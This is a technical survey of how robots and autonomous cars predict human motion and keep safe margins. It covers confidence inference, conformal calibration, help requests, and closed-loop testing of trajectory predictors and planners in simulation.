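Some robots can also ask the person what they intend. Lidard, Pham and colleagues (2024), in *Risk-Calibrated Human-Robot Interaction via Set-Valued Intent Prediction*, point out that a single plan meant to suit every possible human intention can become too conservative. Their robot instead lists the intentions that its predictor rates as plausible, works out the best action for each, and asks only if those actions differ. For example, a robot sorting objects may not know whether a bin is for vegetables or for farm produce, but a carrot goes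 in it either way, so the robot doesn't ask. If the carrot might also belong in a bin for orange things, it does.

Lidard and colleagues set the threshold for "plausible" using a small set of recorded interactions, and their robots needed 5% to 30% less help than the alternatives they tested. A robot can ask for help at a sorting table, where a pause does little harm, but a robot car halfway through a merge has to infer what the other driver will do from how that driver moves.

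## Detecting wrong predictions and widening safety margins

A robot can compare its predictions with what people do as it acts, and leave them more room when the two differ. It can do this by updating its confidence in the human model several times a second during an encounter. Another method, *conformal prediction*, uses the errors from past encounters to calculate how much room to leave in the next one.

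### Inferring how well the model fits

Confidence inference starts from the noisy-rational model, in which the probability $P(u_H \mid s; \beta)$ of an action is proportional to $e^{\beta Q(s, u_H)}$, where $Q$ is the action's value to the person. Researchers traditionally interpret $\beta$ as a measure of how rational the person is. *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions* (Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) instead treats it as the robot's confidence in its model. A pedestrian who walks around a coffee spill is acting rationally, but a model based only on the pedestrian's destination can't account for the detour. Lowering $\beta$ makes the predicted probabilities more even, and at $\beta = 0$ every action is equally likely.

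The robot assigns a probability $b(\beta)$ to each of about ten values of $\beta$ and updates these by Bayes' rule after each action:

$$b_{\text{new}}(\beta) = \frac{P(u_H \mid s; \beta)\, b(\beta)}{\sum_{\beta'} P(u_H \mid s; \beta')\, b(\beta')}.$$

Suppose a pedestrian can only step forward or step sideways, and the robot considers two values of $\beta$. The high value gives a sidestep a probability of 0.1, and the low value gives it 0.5. If the robot starts by treating the two values as equally likely, one sidestep lowers the probability of the high value to 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.5), or 17%. A second lowers it to 4% and a third to 0.8%.

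Confidence in the model falls more slowly if the person has previously behaved as it predicted. If the pedestrian had first taken ten forward steps, each with a probability of 0.9 under high confidence and 0.5 under low, the odds would have been 357 to 1 in favour of high confidence. After three sidesteps, the probability of high confidence would still be 74%. Fisac and colleagues therefore move the probabilities back towards even between observations, so that old evidence gradually counts for less.

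### How the predictions spread

To predict several steps ahead, the robot applies the action probabilities repeatedly for each value of $\beta$, then averages the results, weighted by $b(\beta)$. Suppose its planned path crosses a spot that the pedestrian would reach only by taking three sidesteps in a row. The probability of those sidesteps is 0.1% under high confidence and 12.5% under low confidence. Fisac and colleagues reject any plan whose collision probability exceeds 1% at any moment, so the robot would take this path only under high confidence.

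That rule is more lenient than it looks, because it is applied only to the riskiest moment of a plan. A plan with 20 separate moments of 0.9% risk would pass, although its total risk could be as high as 18%. Fisac and colleagues acknowledge that this is optimistic and rely on replanning to correct it.

Researchers recorded 48 walks by 16 people and replayed them around a simulated quadcopter. In one layout, the walkers avoided a coffee spill that the robot didn't know about. The robot that inferred its confidence in the human model almost always kept a safe distance and reached its goal sooner than robots whose confidence was fixed high or low. When people walked to a destination missing from the model, all three robots kept similar distances from them, but the one with inferred confidence was several seconds faster. When the model was complete, the three performed about equally well. The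 recorded walkers couldn't react to the quadcopter, and the human model also assumed that they wouldn't.

In the coffee-spill layout, even the robot with permanently low confidence came closer to people than the adaptive one, possibly because random actions largely cancel out. Someone who walks at 1 m/s and picks a new direction every half-second typically ends up only about a metre away after three seconds, while someone walking steadily to an unknown destination covers three metres. A low $\beta$ therefore spreads the prediction without giving much weight to a steady walk in an unexpected direction.

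### A monitor that returns to the worst case

A robot can guard against determined movement by asking what the person *could* do and ignoring how likely it is. Tian, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *Safety Assurances for Human-Robot Interaction via Confidence-aware Game-theoretic Human Models*, combined this with inferred confidence. Their monitor runs alongside a robot car's planner:

1. It infers $\beta$ together with the human driver's role, which is either to lead or to make room for the robot.
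2. It discards future human manoeuvres that the model considers very unlikely, and finds the strongest acceleration, braking and turning among the rest.
3. It finds every state from which the robot couldn't be sure of avoiding a collision in the next two seconds if the driver used those controls in the worst possible way.
4. When the cars reach the edge of this unsafe set, a safety controller overrides the planner.

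As $\beta$ falls, fewer manoeuvres count as unlikely, so the unsafe set grows until it covers anything the driver could physically do.

In simulated roundabout merges with a driver who matched the model, the adaptive monitor had an override rate of 4.7, compared with 23.3 for a monitor that always assumed the worst. With a distracted driver who held the controls constant, the rates were 41.7 and 42.1, so the adaptive monitor became almost as cautious as the worst-case one. Neither monitor allowed any collisions.

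Tian and colleagues then removed the confidence check, so the monitor always relied on its model of how drivers lead and follow. The robot collided with the distracted driver in 25% of runs. If this test had 20 runs, like the main comparison, that is five collisions. The result clearly shows the risk of always relying on the model, but 25% is only a rough estimate of the collision rate.

They also tried the reverse, keeping the confidence check but using a model in which people ignore the robot. Even with a cooperative driver, the override rate was 24.7. The driver kept reacting to the robot, which the model couldn't predict, so confidence stayed low. Confidence inference can limit the harm from a poor human model, but the robot then loses most of the model's benefit.

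Many neural networks have no $\beta$ to adjust. *Online Update of Safety Assurances Using Confidence-Based Predictions* (Nakamura and Bansal, 2022) adds one to Trajectron++ by multiplying the variance of its predicted accelerations and turning rates by $1/\beta$. At $\beta = 1$ the predictions are unchanged, and at $\beta = 0.25$ their standard deviations double. In one simulated example, a human driver made a U-turn that the network didn't predict. The robot car crashed without the confidence check, but with it the car detected a possible collision two seconds earlier and stopped in time.

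### How quickly doubt can arrive

An update rule can react only after the person does something surprising. In *Bridging Safety and Learning in Human-Robot Interaction*, Bajcsy (2022) calculated the shortest time in which a robot could learn that a pedestrian in a bookshop wasn't following its model. This ranged from 0.9 to 2.72 seconds, depending on where the pedestrian started. At an ordinary walking speed of 1.4 m/s, the pedestrian would cover 1.3 to 3.8 metres in that time, so the robot needs that much room even when it has no evidence that its model is wrong.

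The same calculation can set the branching time in a contingency plan. In one of Bajcsy's examples, a robot that branched at a hand-picked time, before it had seen enough of the person's movement, collided, while one that waited until the calculated learning time passed safely.

Covariate shift is the more serious limitation, because $\beta$ reflects how well the model has predicted the person so far, while the planner relies on it for a plan the person hasn't yet responded to. If a driver holds a steady speed for ten seconds, the robot has good reason to trust its model of steady driving. The robot then cuts in sharply with the same high confidence, even though it hasn't observed how the driver responds to a sharp merge. A high $\beta$ is therefore a weak reason to try something new, though a low $\beta$ is still a good reason for caution.

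### Setting a margin from past errors

Conformal prediction sets a safety margin from the human model's past errors, without needing a model of why people deviate from its predictions. Suppose engineers have 99 recorded encounters that they didn't use to train the human model. For each encounter, they measure the greatest distance between the person's predicted and actual positions at any moment. They sort the 99 errors and take the 90th smallest as a radius $r$. The planner then keeps the robot at least $r$ plus the required separation from the person's predicted path.

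If the next encounter comes from the same source as the other 99, its error is equally likely to have any rank among the 100. It therefore has a 90% chance of being no larger than the 90th smallest of the recorded errors. In general, for $N$ recordings and a permitted failure rate $\alpha$, the radius is the error with rank

$$k = \lceil (N+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil.$$

This works for any human model, because an inaccurate one produces a large radius. It also covers the whole encounter, because each recording's error is the largest over all its time steps. A stricter guarantee needs more recordings, and 99.9% coverage needs at least 999.

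The 90% is an average over encounters, so if 5% of encounters are sharp merges, the model could fail in all of them and the guarantee could still hold. The 90% is also an average over possible sets of recordings. With 99 recordings, the true coverage of a particular radius is typically about three percentage points above or below 90%.

The 90% coverage guarantee assumes that the next encounter comes from the same distribution as the recordings, but a new robot plan can break that assumption. Suppose engineers calculate the radius from encounters with a slow, distant robot. The prediction errors are small, so the planner uses a small radius and passes closer to people. They step aside or stop, which they didn't do in the recordings, and the radius no longer covers 90% of encounters. Engineers can calculate a new radius from new recordings, but this changes the plan and people's behaviour again.

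### Recalibrating as the plan changes

Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues address this circle by limiting how far each update can outrun its data:

1. Start with a radius $r_0$ that is known to be safe, even if it makes the robot slow, and compute the best plan that respects it.
2. Carry out this plan in $n$ encounters and record how people move.
3. Calculate a high quantile $q$ of the new prediction errors. This radius is valid for the plan the robot has just used.
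4. Add a margin for the next plan, equal to a constant $B$ times the largest change in the robot's controls at any step. $B$ is an upper limit on how far a person's path can shift per unit of change in the controls.
5. Compute a new plan with the enlarged radius, and repeat until the radius and plan settle.

Steps 4 and 5 depend on each other, because the margin depends on the new plan and the new plan depends on the radius. One solution is to search for the smallest radius that satisfies both. A faster one is to assume a limit $L$ on how much the plan changes per metre of radius. With $\rho = BL$, the update when the errors are smaller than the current radius is

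$$r_{\text{new}} = \frac{q + \rho\, r}{1 + \rho}.$$

Suppose the current radius $r$ is 2 metres, the new error quantile $q$ is 1 metre and $\rho = 0.25$. The new radius is 1.2 metres, which covers the 1-metre error plus a margin of 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.2 metres for the 0.8-metre change in radius. If $\rho$ were 10, the radius would shrink only to 1.91 metres. When $q$ is larger than $r$, the new radius is $(q - \rho r)/(1 - \rho)$, which requires $\rho$ to be below 1. If $\rho$ were 1 or more, each increase in the radius could change people's behaviour so much that it required a still larger one.

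The number of encounters per update is a practical obstacle. An unlucky sample can produce a radius that is too small, and $\delta$ is the permitted chance of this. To allow for it, Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues calculate the quantile at a stricter failure rate:

$$\bar\alpha = \alpha - \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

This must be positive, which for $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.05$ requires $n > \ln(20)/0.02 \approx 149.8$, so the robot needs 150 encounters before it can certify any update. With 150 encounters, the radius is the largest error recorded. With 1,000, it is the 939th smallest. Allowing only 1% of encounters to fail would require about 15,000 encounters per update.

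Each update also has its own 5% chance of a bad sample. Over 20 successive updates these chances sum to 100%, so the formula doesn't guarantee that all 20 certificates are valid. The method therefore suits a robot that repeats one encounter many times, such as a shuttle passing the same crossing, much better than a robot car that rarely sees the same scene twice.

### The pedestrian and quadcopter tests

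In their first test, Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues simulated a car and a pedestrian over five seconds. The pedestrian walked at 0.5 m/s and moved away from the car more quickly as it got closer, but the researchers deliberately left this reaction out of the prediction model. They ran 1,000 encounters per update. The radius shrank and settled near 0.78 metres, the value of the car's cost function fell, and coverage stayed at the 90% target.

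When they recalibrated without the extra margin, coverage dropped almost to zero in the early rounds and recovered only after the radius had settled. Methods that kept using errors from the start also had coverage near zero, with a radius of about 0.54 metres. Coverage measures how often the pedestrian stayed within the predicted zone, not collisions. A pedestrian can leave the zone by stepping away from the car, so the early failures show that the guarantee had broken, but not that the car had become dangerous.

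In the second test, one quadcopter flew among five others running learned navigation policies. With 200 flights per update, the radius fell from 8 metres to 3.8 after one update and about 1 after five. The quadcopter made more progress towards its goals, and coverage stayed above 90%. But every method in the comparison avoided all collisions, including those without the margin. The other quadcopters had learned to fly among cautious neighbours and hardly changed their behaviour, so this test provides little evidence about whether the margin improves safety. The radius settled even though $\rho$ was 0.6 and the proof that it settles requires $\rho$ to be below one third. This is encouraging, but the theory doesn't explain it.

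### How sharply people react

If people react more sharply than $B$ allows, the margin is too small and the certificate may be false.

Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues give a general formula for $B$, based on limits on how strongly each step depends on the one before. The formula's value grows exponentially with the horizon. For their simulated pedestrian, assuming the car never comes within 0.8 metres, it gives about 190 metres for each 1 m/s of change in the car's velocity. Changing the velocity by 0.1 m/s would add 19 metres to the radius, but this pedestrian can walk less than 6 metres in five seconds. They concede that the formula can be far too conservative and suggest estimating $B$ from data, by comparing how people move under plans with different radii and taking the steepest change.

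Comparing how a person reacts to two plans is easy in a simulator, which can replay the same pedestrian with the same intentions against each plan. Real people can't repeat an encounter as if it were new, and comparing different people mixes up their reactions to the plan with their individual differences.

A finite $B$ may not exist. A pedestrian at a kerb either crosses or waits, and at some point a tiny change in the car's speed changes the decision. The two resulting paths are metres apart, however small the change in speed. The same is true of a driver deciding whether to yield or close the gap. A limit on reactions is reasonable for small adjustments, such as how far someone leans away from a robot arm, but much less so for yes-or-no decisions, which matter most in a merge.

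The method also assumes that people respond to a given plan the same way in every round, so an old certificate can fail as they get used to the robot.

### Calibrating a team of robots

A separate radius for each neighbour doesn't guarantee that all the predictions hold at once. If each of five predictions holds 90% of the time, all five might hold together only half the time. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (Cherenson and Panagou, 2026) extends the approach to teams of cooperating robots and gives each mission one error score per type of robot. For example, if engineers require at least four of five ground robots to stay within their margin, the score is the fourth smallest of the five errors. The robots' errors can depend on one another in any way.

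They also replace the approximate correction for sample size with an exact one. A certificate is possible once $(1-\alpha)^n \le \delta$. With $\delta = 0.05$, this requires 29 missions instead of 150 for a 10% failure rate, and 299 instead of about 15,000 for a 1% failure rate. The earlier method therefore needed much of its data only because it used a loose inequality. With the minimum number of missions, the margin must equal the largest error recorded. Cherenson and Panagou used 300 to 500 missions per update.

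In simulations of ground robots and drones flying in formation around obstacles, the full method kept coverage above 90%. Without the extra margin for changed behaviour, coverage fell below the target after the first update, and more robots hit obstacles. When each robot calibrated its own margin separately, the drones fell below the target after the fifth update. These results are better evidence for the extra margin than the quadcopter test, because here leaving it out increased collisions.

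No people took part, and the designers knew the robots' equations, whereas nobody has equivalent equations for a driver. For one task, in which drones shared a load, Cherenson and Panagou derived the limit on reactions from the drones' equations and confirmed it by rerunning the same missions with different margins.

### Asking which intention is right

When the robot is unsure which of a few distinct intentions a person has, it can ask them instead of widening its safety margin. In Lidard and colleagues' method, engineers set limits on how often the right action may be missing from the robot's options and how often the robot may ask for help. They then use recorded interactions to find settings that meet both limits.

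In one simulation, two vehicles crossed a room that had five hallways, each wide enough for only one vehicle. The robot didn't know which hallway the simulated human had chosen. After calibration on 400 scenarios, it succeeded in 86% of runs and asked for help in 27%. A robot calibrated by ordinary conformal prediction succeeded about as often (87%) but asked for help in 58% of runs. A robot that never asked for help succeeded in 59%.

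The gain comes partly from tuning how sharply the predictor separates likely intentions from unlikely ones, which ordinary conformal prediction leaves fixed. It also depends on the person knowing what they are going to do and answering truthfully. The guarantee covers only runs in which the robot has acted correctly so far. A wrong action can lead to situations unlike those in the calibration data, so Lidard and colleagues add the permitted rate of wrong actions to the limit on every other risk. With limits of 15% on wrong actions and 30% on help requests, the guaranteed limit on help requests is 45%.

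### What the robot does after an alarm

These methods work at different speeds and promise different things.

| Method | When it reacts | What it guarantees | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inferred confidence (Fisac and colleagues) | After a few surprising actions | A limit on collision risk at each moment, if some value of $\beta$ describes the person | Replans around wider predictions |
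| Confidence-based monitor (Tian and colleagues) | After a few surprising actions | A way to avoid collision for two seconds, if the robot is outside the unsafe set and the driver uses only the controls still allowed | Hands control to a safety controller |
| Iterative calibration (Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues) | After a batch of encounters | A chosen rate of safe encounters, if the limit on reactions is correct | Changes the radius for the next batch |
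| Help requests (Lidard and colleagues) | Before a doubtful action | Limits on wrong actions and on requests, in situations like the calibration data | Waits for the person's answer |

A robot can use calibration to set its normal safety margin and inferred confidence to widen that margin when a particular person behaves unexpectedly. The calibration guarantee doesn't automatically apply to this combination, because a robot that widens its margin mid-encounter follows a different policy from the one engineers calibrated.

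An alarm is useful only if the robot can still do something safe. Tian and colleagues' safety controller chooses the steering and acceleration that best avoid a collision under the worst human response it accounts for. This works if the controller takes over at the edge of the unsafe set. But when confidence drops suddenly, the unsafe set expands, and the robot may already be well inside it. The controller then still tries to avoid a collision, but without any guarantee. It also accounts for only one other car, so avoiding that car could take the robot towards another.

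Cherenson and Panagou's robots return to their original wide margins if they can't find a valid update. This is safe if the original margins still work, which their proof assumes for every round. Around people, that assumption would need regular checks. Wide margins may also leave a robot with no acceptable plan, which is the frozen robot problem again.

Braking is often the default. It worked in Nakamura and Bansal's example, where the robot car could stop before the line at a junction. None of these studies tests whether braking is safe in the middle of a merge. Suppose the robot car has just moved in 15 metres ahead of a human driver, both at 20 m/s. The robot brakes at 6 m/s², and the driver reacts one second later and brakes equally hard. The driver needs 20 metres more than the robot to stop, so the cars collide. Continuing the merge might have been safer.

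Whether braking is a safe fallback also depends on how people respond to it. The human model's training data may include few cases of a robot stopping abruptly in front of someone, so braking needs separate evidence that it is safe. If a robot merging into traffic needs two seconds to recognise a driver who doesn't fit the model, it should remain able to abandon the merge for at least that long.

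## Testing the model and the planner together

Engineers need to test the human model and the planner together, and they can locate a fault more easily if they do so in stages:

1. Score the model's predictions on held-out recordings, meaning recordings kept out of its training data.
2. Let the planner control the robot, and score the same model in the situations the planner gets into.
3. Score the robot's behaviour in those closed-loop runs, including collisions, progress and the effort it causes people.
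4. Repeat the runs with different simulated people.

### From recordings to the planner's own situations

In *Closing the Loop*, Bouzidi, Schlauch and colleagues (2025) tested six neural networks at the first three stages. The networks forecast road users' paths and were trained on four collections of recorded traffic. The researchers measured errors on held-out scenes from those collections, on a fifth collection not used in training, and at every time step of simulated drives in which a planner relied on the forecasts. Each network outputs six possible paths for a road user, and its error is the average distance, in metres, between the real path and the closest of the six.

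The drives used two planners. One uses only the most likely path for each road user, and the other, a contingency planner, prepares for several. The driving score runs from 0 to 1, and a scene scores 0 if the robot car is at fault in a collision. The table shows four of the networks and two reference cases.

| Human model | Parameters (millions) | Error, familiar data | Error, new data | Error, simulated drives | Score, single-path planner | Score, contingency planner |
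|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wayformer | 15.2 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.87 | 0.654 | 0.837 |
| Wayformer-Mini | 3.9 | 0.53 | 0.57 | 0.88 | 0.693 | 0.836 |
| MTR | 65.2 | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.94 | 0.697 | 0.818 |
| MTR-Mini | 9.3 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.98 | 0.697 | 0.850 |
| Simple kinematic rules | – | 2.2–3.9 | 1.9–3.0 | 1.5–2.9 | 0.697 | 0.748 |
| True future motion | – | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.746 | 0.881 |

Wayformer's error rose from 0.50 to 0.57 on the new data and to 0.87 in the simulated drives. For the drives, Bouzidi and colleagues chose 50 scenes in which the robot car and another road user were on course to reach the same spot within three seconds of each other, and they attribute the second increase mainly to these harder scenes. To isolate the planner's effect, engineers could score each network twice on the same scenes, once while the robot car repeats the recorded human drive and once while the planner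 drives.

The other road users replayed their recorded motion regardless of what the robot car did. The planner could therefore expose the networks to unfamiliar situations but couldn't change the other road users' behaviour, so the test leaves out interaction-driven shift.

### Better forecasts and better driving

MTR-Mini has 86% fewer parameters than MTR and made slightly larger errors, but using it led to better driving with the contingency planner and equally good driving with the single-path planner. The test had only 50 scenes, so one collision changes the collision rate by two percentage points. With the contingency planner, there were collisions in one scene using MTR-Mini and in four using MTR. If the two models were equally good, chance would produce a split at least that uneven about 36% of the time. With the single-path planner, there were eight collisions using MTR-Mini and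 six using MTR. The results suggest that the larger network's extra accuracy brought no visible benefit, but they don't suggest that smaller networks are safer.

Small gains in accuracy may not matter much among top-ranked models. Bouzidi and colleagues note that less than 15 cm of error separates the top 100 entries on one public leaderboard. Their contingency planner's driving did not noticeably worsen until the average error in a drive exceeded about 1.3 metres.

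A better forecast also helps only if the planner can use it. Simple kinematic rules such as constant velocity scored as well as MTR with the single-path planner, but scored worst with the contingency planner. The single-path planner scored only 0.585 with AutoBot, the network whose forecasts changed most from one time step to the next, probably because the planner had to keep changing its plan. The contingency planner scored 0.790 with the same network.

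Giving the planner the true future motion of everyone else is a useful check because it removes prediction error. The single-path planner still collided in 12% of scenes and the contingency planner in 2%. These collisions must come from the planner or from the test itself, since a replayed driver can't brake for a car that wasn't in the recording. This check works only with replayed traffic. If people react to the robot, their motion depends on its plan, so there is no single true future to supply.

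### How interaction changes the accuracy score

In an earlier study, *What Truly Matters in Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving?*, Tran, Wu and colleagues (2023) compared eight models of people, from constant velocity to large neural networks, in a simulator of dense city traffic where other road users reacted to the robot's car. They fitted the models to recordings from the same simulator, so a change of city or sensors couldn't explain a drop in accuracy. They tested each model in 50 scenarios with each of two planners. RVO is a simple planner that avoids collisions over a short time window, while DESPOT considers uncertainty and how others will respond.

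Tran and colleagues found no significant correlation between a model's error on the recordings and driving performance, which they measured by averaging scores for safety, speed and comfort. With the DESPOT planner, driving tended to be better when the model had larger errors, though not significantly. When they measured error during the drives instead, larger errors went with worse driving for both planners.

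They summarise the improvement with two percentages. A perfect error measure would have a correlation of −1 with driving performance. Error on recordings fell short of that by 1.00 for RVO and 1.65 for DESPOT. Measuring error during the drives closed 0.77 of the RVO gap (77.0%) and 1.16 of the DESPOT gap (70.3%). These percentages are shares of a change in correlation, so they don't mean that interaction caused 77% of the prediction errors or collisions. They also overlap with other explanations. For RVO, counting only the best of several predicted paths closed 0.70 of the same gap, so the two shares add up to more than the whole. The correlations are also rough, because they are based on eight models.

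DESPOT's results depended on the prediction model's speed as well as its accuracy during the drives. When the simulator ran in real time, constant velocity, which takes one millisecond per forecast, had a driving performance of 0.753. LaneGCN, a neural network that takes 24 milliseconds per forecast, scored 0.637. With 30 times as much computing time, the scores were 0.761 and 0.742. A simulator that pauses while the planner computes therefore hides how much slow forecasts will worsen the robot's driving on the road.

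Two studies disagree about whether forecasts need to be consistent from one time step to the next. Consistency seemed to matter for the single-path planner tested by Bouzidi and colleagues, but it correlated only weakly with driving performance for both planners in the earlier study by Tran and colleagues. A plausible reason is that planners differ in how strongly they react to a changed forecast, so engineers have to measure this reaction in their own planner.

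### What an open-loop score can still predict

Researchers also use open-loop tests to score planners by comparing the path a planner proposes with the one a human drove. *WorldOcc* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared such scores with closed-loop driving in 150 recorded scenes. Across nine planner variants, the closed-loop score correlated at +0.14 with distance error and +0.12 with the open-loop collision rate.

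Feng and colleagues caution that these figures are descriptive and depend on which planners they chose. Two of the nine are versions of one planner, ResWorld, which had low distance errors but drove very badly. Excluding them changes the correlation with distance error in the published scores from +0.14 to about −0.74, so the remaining planners tended to drive better when their errors were smaller. ResWorld shows that a planner with low open-loop error can still drive very badly, but nine variants are too few to establish how often that happens.

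A richer open-loop score can better predict closed-loop performance. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) compares published results from two driving benchmarks. One scores a planner's proposals on safety, progress and comfort without letting traffic react, and the other lets the planner drive. For the eight methods with complete data, the two rankings had a correlation of 0.90, although some methods swapped places. Progress was the best single predictor of closed-loop success (0.83, compared with 0.45 for collision avoidance). Very cautious planners ranked highly in the open-loop test but lost points in the closed-loop test for driving slowly and running out of time.

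*WorkIng* (2026), a benchmark of motorway work zones, found a trade-off between two planners whose overall closed-loop scores differed by only 0.02. One completed more of its route by driving more aggressively, while the other committed fewer infractions. Engineers choosing between them need separate scores for route completion and infractions. An open-loop test can miss such differences because the recording fixes how far the car travels.

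Separating the scores by time also helps. *Goal-Oriented Reactive Simulation for Closed-Loop Trajectory Prediction* (2026) reports collisions and distance error at every half-second up to six seconds, so readers can see when a robot car starts to drift. An average over the whole drive can be the same for a model that is slightly wrong throughout and one that is accurate for two seconds and then fails.

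### Simulated people outside their own training data

Learned models also control the simulated people in many closed-loop tests, and a planner can lead those models into situations outside their training data. Pourkeshavarz, Liu and Rhinehart (2026) measured this in *AutoWorld*, which generates traffic using a model trained on recorded drives and laser scans. In the usual tests, the model drives every car, including the one that represents the robot. They then let outside planners drive that car.

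| Who drives the robot car | Collisions | Time off the road | Physically feasible motion |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoWorld itself | 8.14% | 5.93% | 94.89% |
| Rule-based planner | 10.48% | 12.69% | 89.38% |
| Learned planner | 13.05% | 13.25% | 88.05% |

Time off the road more than doubled, and less of the motion was physically feasible. The collision figures aren't strictly comparable, because the first covers all collisions and the other two cover only those with the robot car. Some of the off-road time may also come from the planners' own driving. Even so, the changes suggest that the simulated drivers behaved less realistically around a car that AutoWorld didn't control.

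Pourkeshavarz and colleagues describe AutoWorld as robust, and it is more robust than Nexus, an earlier traffic simulator. Nexus had a collision rate of 27.19% when it drove every car. When the outside planners drove the robot car, Nexus's simulated cars hit it in 34.51% and 38.29% of cases.

A simulator's realism score may not reveal this weakness if the simulator drives every car during scoring. Engineers should therefore track how often the simulated people leave the road or hit one another during each planner test. If those rates are much higher than usual, the planner has probably put the simulated people in situations their training data didn't cover, and the planner's score is doubtful.

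### Changing the simulated people

A planner's score can depend heavily on how the other cars behave. Two papers show this with the same two planners, the rule-based PDM-Closed and PlanTF, a neural network that copies human driving. *CaRL* (Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues, 2025) tested them in 1,118 scenes, first with replayed traffic and then with cars that follow the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM). *nuPlan-R* (Peng, Yao and colleagues, 2025) used harder scenes and replaced the IDM cars with a learned traffic model. Scores range from 0 to 100.

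| Who drives the robot car | General scenes, replayed traffic | General scenes, IDM traffic | Hard scenes, IDM traffic | Hard scenes, learned traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed | 92.8 | 92.1 | 75.19 | 67.33 |
| PlanTF | 84.6 | 76.1 | 60.34 | 73.41 |
| Replay of the human driver | 93.5 | 80.3 | 68.80 | 85.85 |

In the hard scenes, PDM-Closed led the other planner by 15 points in IDM traffic but trailed it by 6 in learned traffic. In a random sample of scenes, PDM-Closed led in both kinds of traffic.

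Peng and colleagues think that rule-based planners benefit from the simplicity of IDM traffic. An IDM car responds to the car ahead of it but doesn't move aside, and at junctions it may ignore the robot car and take the right of way. Cars driven by a learned model can steer around the robot car or yield to it, and their times to collision are closer to those in real traffic.

Engineers can use the replayed human drive to check the simulated traffic. The drive succeeded on the real road, so a low score suggests that the simulated cars behaved differently from the real ones. In Jaeger and colleagues' test, changing from replayed traffic to IDM cars lowered the replayed drive's collision score from 98.8 to 85.6, because the replayed car couldn't respond to the changed traffic. PlanTF's collision score rose slightly, but it lost points because its progress score fell from 90.7 to 77.2.

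The higher human score in learned traffic supports Peng and colleagues' view that this traffic is more realistic, but it isn't independent evidence. Their simulator runs the learned model only for the cars most likely to interact with the robot and replays the rest, so a replayed human drive fits in with them. PlanTF and the learned traffic also imitate recorded drivers, so they may share habits that real drivers don't have, much as agents trained by self-play do.

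The reversal also depends on the measure. In the hard scenes with learned traffic, the two planners avoided major failures, such as serious collisions or leaving the road, about equally often (PDM-Closed in 80.88% of scenes and PlanTF in 79.41%). But PlanTF did reasonably well on every core measure in 67.28% of scenes, compared with 46.69% for PDM-Closed.

Feng and colleagues changed the traffic in another way, by testing planners among drivers trained to collide with them. A network called Ego-MLP, which doesn't perceive other traffic, scored 0.244 among replayed drivers and 0.241 among ordinary learned drivers, but only 0.065 among the hostile ones. A planner that just drove straight on fell only from 0.227 to 0.221, so planners that ignore traffic aren't all equally vulnerable. Even in replayed traffic, the learned planners completed at most a third of their routes on average, so some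 may have escaped the hostile drivers by failing early.

### A household user who adapts

The choice of simulated user can determine whether a robot appears to help. Patel and Chernova tested robots that predict which household objects a person will need and move them in advance. They compared two simulated users in three simulated households. The scripted user follows a recorded routine, skips whatever the robot has already done, and fetches objects from wherever the robot left them. The adapting user, run by a language model, can accept the robot's action, undo it, or move the object somewhere else.

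The F1 score in the table combines how often the robot's actions were right with how much of the useful work it did. Net actions saved are the actions the robot spared the user minus the extra ones the user took to undo its mistakes, as a share of the actions the user normally takes.

| Robot | F1, recordings | F1, scripted user | F1, adapting user | Net actions saved, scripted user | Net actions saved, adapting user |
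|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SLaTe-PRO | 0.634 | 0.264 | 0.216 | 16.6% | 2.1% |
| STREAK | 0.677 | 0.296 | 0.002 | 20.3% | −159.9% |
| GAP | – | 0.452 | 0.388 | 30.8% | 17.7% |
| Perfect foresight | – | 0.651 | 0.617 | 51.3% | 44.4% |

SLaTe-PRO and STREAK are earlier methods, and GAP is Patel and Chernova's own. STREAK scored better than SLaTe-PRO on recordings and saved the scripted user more actions. It saved 20.3% of that user's actions but disrupted another 48.3%, for example by leaving an object where the user didn't expect it. The adapting user performed about 2.6 times as many actions with STREAK as without a robot, even though Patel and Chernova had limited STREAK to two actions per time step with this user to keep it from running out of control.

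Patel and Chernova explain the failure partly by compounding error. In their analysis, the robot starts with an error rate $\varepsilon_0$, and each error raises the rate by $k$ because it leaves the home in a less familiar state. After $(1-\varepsilon_0)/k$ errors, the robot is wrong at every step. If $\varepsilon_0$ is 10% and $k$ is one percentage point, this happens after 90 errors, which take about 235 steps on average. At a constant 10% error rate, they would take 900. A test on recordings cannot measure the decline because it returns the home to its recorded state before each prediction. The analysis assumes that nothing lowers the error rate, which is pessimistic because a user who puts things back may also restore a familiar state.

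People may also choose new goals when a robot helps them. In one example, someone who usually makes a quick breakfast of scrambled eggs, toast and hash browns makes a vegetable omelette once the robot takes over the toast and hash browns. A robot that scores perfectly against the recorded breakfast will prepare for the wrong meal. The simulated users could not adopt new goals, so the experiment doesn't measure this effect.

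GAP did better with both users. It tracks the user's goals as well as individual actions, learns which placements the user accepts, and avoids repeating one the user has just rejected. When Patel and Chernova trained it only on the user's actions and the robot actions the user accepted, net actions saved fell by 14.3 percentage points with the scripted user, so a robot's training data should include its mistakes. They acknowledge that the language model's responses still need to be checked in studies with real users.

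### Finding the errors that changed the outcome

A robot in use makes many wrong predictions, and most may not affect what it does. Nakamura, Tian and Bajcsy (2024), in *Not All Errors Are Made Equal*, identify the harmful ones by looking back at what people did and asking whether the robot could have chosen a better plan. If $\hat u_R$ and $\hat u_H$ are the actions that the robot and the person really took, then

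$$\text{regret} = \max_{u_R} R_R(u_R, \hat u_H) - R_R(\hat u_R, \hat u_H).$$

Suppose the robot wrongly predicts that a distant car will change lanes but still chooses the best plan. Its regret is zero, however large the prediction error. If the robot merges in front of a driver who doesn't yield, it gets a reward of −100 when waiting would have given it 2, so its regret is 102.

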